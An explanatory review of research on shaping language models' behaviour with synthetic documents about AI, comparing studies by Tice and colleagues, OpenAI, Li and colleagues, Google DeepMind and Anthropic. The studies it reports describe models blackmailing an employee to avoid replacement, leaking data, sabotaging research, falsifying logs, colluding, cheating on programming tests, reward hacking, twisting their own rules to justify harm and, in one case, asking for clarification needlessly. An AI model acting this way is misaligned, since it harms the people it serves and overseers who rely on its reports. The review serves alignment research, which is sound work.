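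Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues finetuned their models on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned. Earlier training on documents about well-behaved AI had changed which action the models chose by default, but it gave no consistent protection against this finetuning. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one model trained on those documents recommended "absolute censorship".

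The added documents reduced the models' other abilities only slightly on average. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, the model with ordinary data averaged 49%, the model with positive documents throughout 45%, and the two with late documents 47%. Some individual losses were larger, such as on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where positive documents throughout reduced the score from 66% to 55%. Negative documents reduced it to 54%, so the good behaviour in the positive documents did not cause the drop. When the researchers combined positive documents with filtering, the score stayed at 66%, which suggests that some of these losses came from chance variation between training runs.

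### How close the documents were to the test

The models that wrote the documents worked from the test questions. Their instructions described the situation, the action the AI took and the action it rejected, and asked for a text in which the AI makes this choice. The models only had to avoid copying the options word for word. For the question about designing a successor, one positive document is a textbook chapter called "Aligning a Successor AI to Official Goals".

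Suppose Tern's developer wrote 2,800 documents about assistants that refuse to invent a year for an engraver, then asked Tern to choose between inventing a year and admitting that it didn't know one. A correct choice would show that Tern could use the documents, but it would be weak evidence of what Tern would do in a long conversation with an impatient engraver.

The textbook questions are a better test, because their situations were new. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and with the same kind of contrast between the options. In many questions, the aligned AI reports something to its overseers while the misaligned AI keeps quiet or gains some independence. A model that learned to choose the option with the report would do well on both sets.

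The approved answers are also easy to identify. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when its prompt described it as helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the answers are clear. It also means that a model can score highly just by identifying the approved action and selecting it. The model gives up nothing by choosing that action in a test, so a high score can't show that a described disposition governs its conduct.

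Another experiment suggests that similarity to the questions mattered. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining. One retold novels in the public domain, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly added token. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents based on the questions. Tice and colleagues think the main reason for this difference may be similarity to the test. But many of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, so stories also contain less about how an AI behaves. The models may also have been too small to apply a story about a river journey to a decision about AI oversight.

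Personality tests also point to a narrow effect. Before post-training, the positive documents lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but they hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the negative traits.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's researchers tested whether the effect would persist in a larger model with more demanding post-training. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of negative documents. A third copy skipped this stage. Unlike Tice and colleagues, they mixed no other text with the documents.

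The researchers then trained all three copies to reason, using supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. Rewards depended on whether an answer was correct. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The three models scored similarly on tests of science and programming.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on positive documents chose the aligned action most often and the model trained on negative documents least often, as expected. All three models did much better than the smaller models and differed less from one another, especially on the textbook questions. The documents still influenced these answers after a large amount of reinforcement learning.

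The researchers then ran seven conversational tests. Some used prompts based on clauses in OpenAI's Model Spec, or real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to produce deception. Others gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it, or to remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. On five of the seven, the models trained on positive documents scored about the same as those trained on negative ones. The positive documents led to better behaviour in the blackmail test, and the negative ones did so on a set of difficult problems that called for concern about people's long-term well-being.

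Both models scored at least as well as the model trained without the documents on all seven tests, and did clearly better on the blackmail test and the problems about well-being. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI they read about, because the model trained on negative documents should have scored worse.

In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents on multi-step tasks. Some tests measured covert actions, such as breaking a rule or deliberately doing poor work. Others were programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained with positive documents did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

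### Which explanations the studies can separate

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell from a direct comparison why OpenAI's results were weaker. Some of the possible explanations, however, involve factors that vary within a single study.

| Possible explanation | What the two studies tested |
|---|---|
| Model size | Each study used a single size |
| Amount of data | OpenAI used one amount; Tice and colleagues changed amount and timing together |
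| Timing | Tice and colleagues varied it, but tested only two-option questions |
| Later reinforcement learning | OpenAI tracked scores as it progressed; Tice and colleagues did not use it |
| Kind of document | Tice and colleagues compared scenarios with fiction, on two-option questions |
| Salience of the topic | OpenAI compared opposite documents on the same topic, but not documents on another topic |
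| Awareness of being tested | Neither study measured it |

OpenAI's three sets of tests used the same trained models, so size, amount of data, timing and reinforcement learning cannot by themselves explain why the documents affected the two-option questions but not the agent tasks. The effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents, which supports the view that the models learned something fairly specific to the situations they had read about. But the agent tasks also required longer chains of decisions, so they differed from the questions in more than their similarity to the documents.

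Any of the other factors might still affect how far the documents' influence reaches. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team with Korbak, bears on two of them. The researchers trained models on documents about AI that misbehaves only in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly added token. They then finetuned the models on harmful advice, with a prompt that placed them in this mode, and tested them without that prompt. In a 120-billion-parameter model, misalignment on questions unlike the finetuning data was 17%, compared with 41% for a model with the same finetuning and prompts but no documents.

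The method did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion. This shows that a method that works in one model may fail in a larger or smaller one from the same family. A similar failure could have happened between Tice and colleagues' model and OpenAI's. The results don't show that middle-sized models are best, because O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method for the middle size.

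More documents did not always help either. The effect was slight with 10 million tokens and strongest with 300 million, where misalignment on the less similar questions was 19%. With 1.8 billion tokens, misalignment rose again to 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect negation neglect, in which a model that sees enough examples learns the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it. OpenAI suggests its 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues needed only 500 million for a large effect on their own questions, but nobody has tested whether several billion would change the behaviour of an agent.

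The effect of timing is just as uncertain. OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining, and its researchers suggest that the effects of documents added earlier might persist better during reinforcement learning.

The differences on the two-option questions remained after reinforcement learning, so it did not simply erase what the models had learned. It also improved behaviour in six of the seven conversation tests, and OpenAI found that it mattered more than the documents did on the tests least like those documents. Anthropic, by contrast, used other documents, including fictional stories, and reports gains that persisted through reinforcement learning.

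OpenAI's experiment may have missed most of the value of positive documents because it included no safety training. Berglund and colleagues and Hahm and colleagues both found that descriptions had their largest effect once later training rewarded or demonstrated related behaviour. Positive documents may likewise mainly make it easier for later training to teach good behaviour, but no later stage of OpenAI's experiment taught such behaviour directly. However, Tice and colleagues did include safety examples in post-training, and this did not widen the gap between the models with and without positive documents. Giving OpenAI's three models the same safety training and then repeating the agent tests would settle the question.

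### A topic on the model's mind

OpenAI's researchers propose that both sets of documents made AI misconduct more salient, so the model learned good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This would explain why documents about badly behaved AI improved some scores. It would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that a model trained on negative documents throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did.

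Salience cannot explain all of these results. Tice and colleagues' late negative documents made models worse, even after post-training, and the positive and negative documents had opposite effects on OpenAI's model on the original questions. Hu and colleagues' opposing documents about reward hacking also had opposite effects on several models, in tasks where the models wrote ordinary replies.

Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude, the assistant the models were meant to be, while Tice and colleagues' documents concern many systems, such as an AI monitor called Astra. A model might learn what Astra does without taking it as a guide to its own conduct, especially when the task's prompt never mentions that the model is an AI. Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI tested this possibility, but it gives Tern's developer another reason to name Tern in the documents.

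OpenAI's comparison also lacks a control for the extra training. The model without documents skipped that stage, so the benefit in conversation might have come from training on 340 million more tokens of any tidy, model-written text. Showing that the topic mattered would require a fourth model trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their own method with a control of this kind. In some of their documents, the AI in quarantine mode connects every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves just as it does elsewhere. These documents reduced misalignment on the less similar questions by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour, so much of the benefit did not depend on describing misconduct. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of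 finetuning on examples, documents about harmless topics did not protect the model, while documents describing a mixture of several kinds of misconduct did. Salience may therefore explain part of the benefit in finetuning but not in reinforcement learning.

A model might also behave better because it has learned to recognise a test. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents describe evaluations, monitoring and traps for misbehaving AI, so a model that has read thousands of them could notice that a blackmail scenario looks artificial and behave well. Both positive and negative documents would teach a model to recognise tests, which would explain why both improved the scores. OpenAI's researchers raise this possibility but did not measure it. They could compare how the models behave in the obviously staged tests and in the real ChatGPT conversations, and check how often each model's reasoning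 mentions a test.

### Later attempts to build in resistance

Tice and colleagues had failed to protect their models against emergent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine documents offered some protection, but a prompt that placed the model in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary word instead of the special token, raised misalignment from 17% to 37% on questions less similar to the finetuning data. "Sandbox mode" raised it to 27%. A simpler method, telling the model during finetuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, worked about as well as the quarantine documents on these questions and better on questions like those in the finetuning data.

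*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure with a different kind of description. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to reward hack from becoming bad in other ways, but they did not. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues had succeeded with documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The results may differ partly because *Shallow Beliefs* used low-rank adaptation on a model that had already had its chat training.

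Geodesic Research, which led Tice and colleagues' study, now describes positive documents in pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a developer's full post-training. It has moved from pretraining models from scratch to midtraining larger ones, mostly with 120 billion parameters. It will next train such models with reinforcement learning on agent tasks that might reward misconduct, to test whether documents and early examples can keep the models from learning it.

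## Documents about a model's principles before examples of behaviour

OpenAI's researchers gave their model no later training in good behaviour, so only the documents could change its conduct. In model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, a base model trains first on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, then on conversations in which an assistant follows that spec. The documents only have to influence what the model learns from the conversations. They come first because they explain the conversations, whereas Jiang and colleagues put practice questions before documents to help a model retrieve facts.

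### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Suppose a developer wants a model to favour things that most people can afford, but only has conversations about cheese. In one of them, the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. That fits a general preference for affordable things, but it also fits a fondness for American products, or a taste for certain cheeses and nothing more. Li and colleagues turned this ambiguity into an experiment:

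1. They wrote two Model Specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values.
2. They generated documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.
3. They finetuned both copies on exactly the same conversations about cheese.
4. They tested both copies on subjects that the conversations never mentioned.

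The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same conversations about cheese, so the difference must come from the documents. Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These models expressed the intended value less often than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

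One way to picture the result is as a choice between two explanations of the examples:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Here E is the set of conversations, A is "this assistant values affordability" and B is "this assistant values America". Both values predict cream cheese about equally well, so P(E | A) / P(E | B) is close to 1 and the conversations cannot show which value the assistant has. The documents can, by changing P(A) / P(B). The conversations are still evidence against the assistant having neither value. This calculation shows what each kind of training could contribute, though a neural network doesn't literally carry it out.

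Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and found a less regular effect. They pointed out that pro-American documents might simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it trained on next. To measure whether the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations, they calculated

I = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model expresses the value. If the effects of the two kinds of training simply add up, I is zero. Across the twelve combinations of model and value, I was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model had an I of 0.16 for pro-American values but none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had 0.20 for affordability and none for pro-American values. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not have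 all of the original data and scoring code, so some of this inconsistency may be noise. But a developer can't assume that the cheese result will hold for a different model or value.

An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* gives better evidence that documents can guide later learning. About 19,000 documents said that models which reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original Llama model did not make. After reinforcement learning taught the model to reward hack, the model then justified its answers to ethical questions by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

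The same study's documents in defence of reward hacking made misalignment worse instead of preventing it. *Shallow Beliefs* attributes the contrast to what the model already associates with reward hacking. Pretraining had probably linked reward hacking to misconduct, but not to a theory of ethics. The model also has no strong view about cheese to overcome.

Documents can also affect which parts of an example a model carries over. When O'Brien and colleagues finetuned models on harmful advice written in German, those trained on the quarantine documents still learned to answer in German elsewhere but learned less of the harmful behaviour.

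### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues next tested more consequential behaviour than cheese preferences. In this test, a model runs a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were conversations with one user message and one reply, so they gave the model no practice at using email or finding such an opportunity by itself.

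The Model Spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models only on the demonstrations, with or without written reasoning before each reply. The version with reasoning follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about their rules. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action, and the results Baines and colleagues got when they retested the released models.

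| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retest | Qwen3-32B | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these rates. Adding documents had a very large benefit for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, where demonstrations with reasoning already worked well, the benefit was 7 points in the original test and only 3 in the retest.

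Models trained on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also did better than models trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could be useful because developers read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, and training directly on reasoning may make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

This test comes closer than Tice and colleagues' two-option questions to showing that a description governs the model's behaviour, because the model has to notice the opportunity to misbehave among its emails, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. However, the Model Spec addressed the motives that the test involves, so the result doesn't show that the same documents would stop an agent from, say, falsifying a report to please a client.

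Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same level of misalignment. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning, and a tenth as many with it. The largest set was only 64 times the size of the smallest, so the sixtyfold reduction means that Qwen3 with documents and close to 1,250 demonstrations matched Qwen3 without documents and with close to 80,000. These figures exclude the training tokens in the documents and come from one training run per condition.

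Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of documents may not persist under very large amounts of reasoning training, which would be consistent with OpenAI's results. On Qwen3, enough demonstrations with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero with or without documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, although a harder test might.

### A few examples against the documents

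A developer's demonstrations will contain mistakes, and some may contradict the spec. To measure the harm, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good replies in Li and colleagues' demonstrations with ones that opposed the spec. When 2% of replies opposed it, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5 model trained on documents, and from 44% to 65% in the one trained without them. At 20%, the model trained on documents reached 67%, the same as the original Qwen2.5. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original level only when 80% of the replies opposed the spec.

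The documents therefore reduced misalignment at every level of contamination but did not make the model resistant to contamination. Li and colleagues' paper had suggested greater robustness. Baines and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point of Li and colleagues' model, which misbehaved about half the time before it saw any opposing replies and so had less room to get worse.

Baines and colleagues also built a test in an invented world of sea trade, where an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110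 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the other documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first figure fell from 90% to 13%, and the second from 92% to 46%. Training on the charter documents had used 190 million tokens.

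But these examples are stronger evidence than their 2% share suggests. The other 98% fit both motives, so a clerk who always chose the cheapest crew would match every example, while one who always followed the charter would get the 164 replacements wrong. In the earlier formula, P(E | A) / P(E | B) is therefore no longer close to 1 and can outweigh what the documents contributed. The result for the email agent is more worrying, because there the remaining 98% of the conversations supported the spec.

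Asking the charter-trained models about the charter would not have revealed the change, because they discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the 164 opposing examples. In another experiment, a version of Gemma 4 that reasons before answering learned the task by reinforcement learning. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. When the model did not reason, much less of the documents' effect remained after reinforcement learning (an 8% advantage over a control) than after supervised examples (34%).

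Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model follows principles that no example demonstrates. Their examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked cases of a clerk applying them.

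Demonstrations can even weaken the rules they leave out. In another test, documents described an invented programming language called Python 4, and the examples used only four of its eight tested rules. These are the shares of test problems in which the models applied the rules:

| Model and rules | After documents | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, demonstrated rules | 76% | 91% |
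| GLM-4.5-Air, other rules | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B, demonstrated rules | 16% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B, other rules | 48% | 9% |

The examples may have taught the models that Python 4 code has only the features shown in their solutions. Hahm and colleagues' model may have stopped sounding like a duck for a similar reason. A developer who describes ten traits of Tern should therefore demonstrate each at least occasionally, and should test any undemonstrated traits before and after finetuning.

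### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about what a Model Spec should contain. Clear rules are easier to check but may not cover a new situation. Explaining the reasons behind them could help a model work out what to do there, but reasons may be too vague to constrain it. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules, and Claude's constitution relies more on judgement. Li and colleagues used their method to compare the two approaches.

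Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules. Another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many more specific subrules. The specs with explanations and with subrules were equally long, and they used the same number of training tokens for all three specs.

Both additions reduced misalignment on the email-agent tests. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, if Tern had a rule against inventing dates, it might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the engraver only asked for a date that sounds right.

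| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specs were the same length, so extra text alone can't explain why reasons worked better than subrules. A reason can show why an excuse misses the point, rather than just covering one more case as a subrule does. If Tern's documents explain that an invented date could be permanently carved in stone, the rule is clearly meant to cover the engraver's request for any plausible date. The difference was small on Qwen3, which rarely misused its rules to begin with.

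In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little benefit from giving reasons for a model's rules. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b with the same five rules, including rules to avoid harm, be honest and favour America. The first gave no reasons, the second stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the rule to favour America. They trained a model on each constitution with documents, then example conversations, then reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution. When asked about their preferences, the models' answers repeated the reasons in their constitutions.

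The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three became about equally harmful and claimed about equally often that the rule against harm didn't apply. When a request concerned shopping with stolen credit cards, the model without reasons wrote that the crime was not violent, while the model with American reasons wrote that the user only wanted an analysis. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the two constitutions tested also produced no clear difference.

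The two studies tested reasons under different conditions. Li and colleagues never rewarded their models for breaking the spec, but Khursheed and colleagues did, so any excuse that let a model break it led to a higher reward. The reasons also differed in kind. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution said that the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which gives a model a motive for obeying the rule but little help in deciding what counts as harm.

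Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Before the opposing reinforcement learning, their model with American reasons took harmful actions in an email-agent test about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two models did so somewhat more often. This slightly favours giving reasons, but one run of each model can't establish it. There is some evidence so far that good reasons help a model interpret its rules, but no evidence that they keep it following those rules once training rewards breaking them.

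### Positive traits for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, to see whether it would work on a leading developer's own model. The team began with a short list of positive traits and generated documents and conversations that showed them. The documents included Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, written as if from a world in which Gemini has the traits. The conversations mostly showed Gemini giving advice on difficult personal situations. To produce them, the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of the relevant trait, had it write and refine a reply, then removed the description before training.

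The conversations contained only one user message each, so the team chose four tests that differed from them:

- Gemini acts as a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm increasingly severe delusions.
- Gemini works on tasks where breaking a constraint would improve its performance.
- Gemini runs a company's email and faces replacement or a conflict over its goals.
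- An auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and changes its approach as the conversation develops.

Training on conversations improved the results on all four, with gains from mild to significant. Training on documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from conversations.

The longer tests revealed problems that a single question would miss. For example, a single question can't show whether a model changes its mind whenever the user disagrees, because the user hasn't replied yet.

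The team also tested whether the models knew the traits. They asked open questions such as "What are three important values?", and another model scored how well each point in the answer matched the list. Training on documents raised these scores much more than training on conversations did. But the early models trained on documents did not reliably show the traits in conversation, so the traits could be extracted from these models but did not govern their behaviour. The behaviour improved only after further attempts.

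Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes the same problem with planted facts in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Its models could state the facts when asked but often didn't use them in tasks. One remedy was to write documents closer to the task. A general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a program, so the documents could describe programmers adding error handling to that kind of program. Slocum and colleagues had used a marker and web text to stop planted facts from coming up in unrelated contexts. Apollo's researchers wanted the facts to come up more readily, so they left out the marker and sometimes the web text as well.

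These remedies make sense when an experimenter needs a model to act on a fact. They are less useful for showing that a character trait generalises, because the closer the documents are to the test, the less the test shows about how the model behaves in new situations.

The Gemini team also found documents much harder to use than conversations. The team spent many weeks without positive results, and midtraining often severely damaged the model's abilities. Some of these attempts started from a model that already had chat training, and the documents may have erased part of it. The damage also made safety results hard to interpret, because a model that didn't carry out a harmful action might have refused or might have lost the ability to use its tools. The synthetic conversations caused a similar problem because they contained no tool use, and some models then made up reasons for not using tools.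 Mixing in ordinary chat data helped, and the models in the final comparison mostly kept their abilities.

### How "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

One of the traits was appropriate agency, which includes asking for clarification when a request is unclear. The team generated conversations in which the model did this, and each looked reasonable by itself. After training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?".

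If every request in the data is unclear, "always ask" predicts the replies as well as the intended rule, "if the request is unclear, ask". The same can happen with documents if each one places Gemini in a situation that calls for the trait.

A small calculation shows why exceptions matter. Let q be the share of training cases in which the trait would be out of place and the assistant does not show it. A model that ignores the situation and shows the trait with a fixed probability r has an average loss of

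L(r) = −(1 − q) log r − q log(1 − r)

which is lowest when r = 1 − q. If q is zero, the best r is 1 and the loss is zero, so the model gains nothing by learning when the trait applies. If q is 0.2, the lowest possible loss is about 0.50 with natural logarithms, whereas a model that takes the situation into account can still reach zero. Training now rewards it for learning the condition. Tern's documents should therefore include plenty of questions that it can answer and does, without any display of doubt.

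In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a similar failure to its source in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In about 250 of the roughly 940,000 training examples, the assistant rejected false claims about inventions, such as when it was asked when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to respond to the form of the question rather than to whether the claim was true.

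Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on different mixtures. Either removing the rejections or adding correctly answered questions about true inventions reduced the error, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. They also found other accidental patterns. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in one set of programming examples, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code.

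Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic documents. Nobody would notice this kind of repetition by checking examples one at a time. The researchers began giving the generator a list of names, phrases and other patterns to avoid, and supplied random names for it to use.

The Gemini team's automated search for patterns has three steps. First, a language model looks through batches of training texts for recurring features. The program then merges similar features and keeps those that appear in more than one batch. Finally, a model counts how often each remaining feature occurs in a larger sample.

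The search showed that many conversations opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that this habit made Gemini more likely to confirm delusions, so they removed those conversations and retrained the model. The retrained model opened 20% of its replies with emotional validation, down from 26%, but did no better on the delusion test. In a separate run, they removed conversations that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. That habit fell from 52% to 41%, and the delusion score again stayed about the same. Models therefore pick up such habits from synthetic data, but a plausible explanation of the harm these habits cause can be wrong.

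The team has not tested most of its midtraining advice by ablation, which means removing one part of a method, retraining the model and comparing the results. It did not run comprehensive ablations of its advice on documents, and presents that advice as a list of the main differences between its successful and unsuccessful attempts.

| Recommendation | Evidence from the Gemini study |
|---|---|
| Search the data for over-represented patterns | Removing two patterns changed the model's style but not its delusion score |
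| Mix synthetic conversations with ordinary chat data | Fewer problems than with later finetuning on synthetic data alone |
| Start midtraining from a pretrained model, before chat training | Experience only, no ablation |
| Plan which trait each document shows, how it appears and why the action shows it | Experience only, no ablation |
| Criticise each document and rewrite it from scratch | Experience only, no ablation |
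| Explain how to balance the traits and when not to apply them | Experience only, no ablation |
| Ban stock plots and corporate praise | Experience only, no ablation |

In one of the stock plots, a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises it was right. The team thinks this taught a muddled lesson, because much of each story presented Gemini's good behaviour as a mistake.

Slocum and colleagues' results for false facts support revising each document but suggest that realism is less important. Realism could matter more for character than for facts, because a contrived plot can teach a model something about how its character behaves. A developer could test this by generating the same documents about Tern with and without the stock plots, training a model on each set, and giving both models to the engraver.

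## Claude trained on its constitution and on fiction

Google DeepMind's team struggled to get results from documents about Gemini, but Anthropic has used document training for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues describe the experiments behind this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models, so the results come from models close to the ones customers use.

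The work began with a failure in one version of the email-agent test, where Claude learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each contains a tempting way to misbehave. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data.

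### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training on other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations about AI learned in pretraining. They favour the third. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it may not have carried over to a model running an email account. The model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

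A rough way to write this hypothesis is

P(harm) = g · S + (1 − g) · B

where g is how far the model treats the situation as one that its safety training covers, S is the probability of harm if it behaves as that training taught it, and B is the probability if it falls back on pretraining. A developer can broaden the safety training, which raises g, or change what the model expects of AI systems, which lowers B. Kutasov and colleagues use documents mainly for the second purpose.

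The first piece of evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less under the name Claude than under another, randomly chosen name. Its safety training was apparently tied in part to the character called Claude. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only some of the problem.

The name test also can't show where the bad behaviour came from. To investigate this, Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their post-training on a smaller model. Harmful behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the training had been causing it. However, this run focused on safety data, so training on programming or other skills may still have contributed.

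The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations directly. They had a pretrained model write openly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then gave it general chat training. The resulting model took harmful actions in the honeypots significantly less often than a model trained without the stories, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests.

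This fits the hypothesis, but the stories could also have taught good conduct without replacing anything the model had learned from science fiction. Repeating the name test after the story training would help distinguish these explanations. If stories about AI in general improve the model's fallback behaviour, they should help most in scenarios where it has a name other than Claude.

### Documents and fiction at a larger scale

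For the main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues generated several kinds of document about the constitution. Some described Claude as following it, and some described AI systems in general that way. Others stated that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in other respects, much like the rule linking owls to acacia trees in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think this discussion lets a model explore the details instead of receiving them as orders. They also think the variety of formats helped. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that varied documents made false facts more usable than paraphrases did.

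Training Claude on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced its blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19% and was still falling as the corpus approached 350 million tokens.

OpenAI had used about as many tokens, so corpus size alone probably does not explain why its documents had so little effect on agents. The two studies' findings also differ less than their headline results suggest, because OpenAI's positive documents did improve behaviour in a blackmail test.

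Anthropic's corpus contained more than descriptions. The instructions for revising the documents allowed example conversations with Claude and required any words attributed to Claude to fit the constitution. Demonstrations in the documents may therefore have caused part of the fall to 19%. Replacing them with descriptions of equal length, as Baines and colleagues did, would show how much.

Kutasov and colleagues intended about 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) specifically to show a character with good "mental health", who sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. A narrator describes what the character thinks and feels while deciding what to do. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users.

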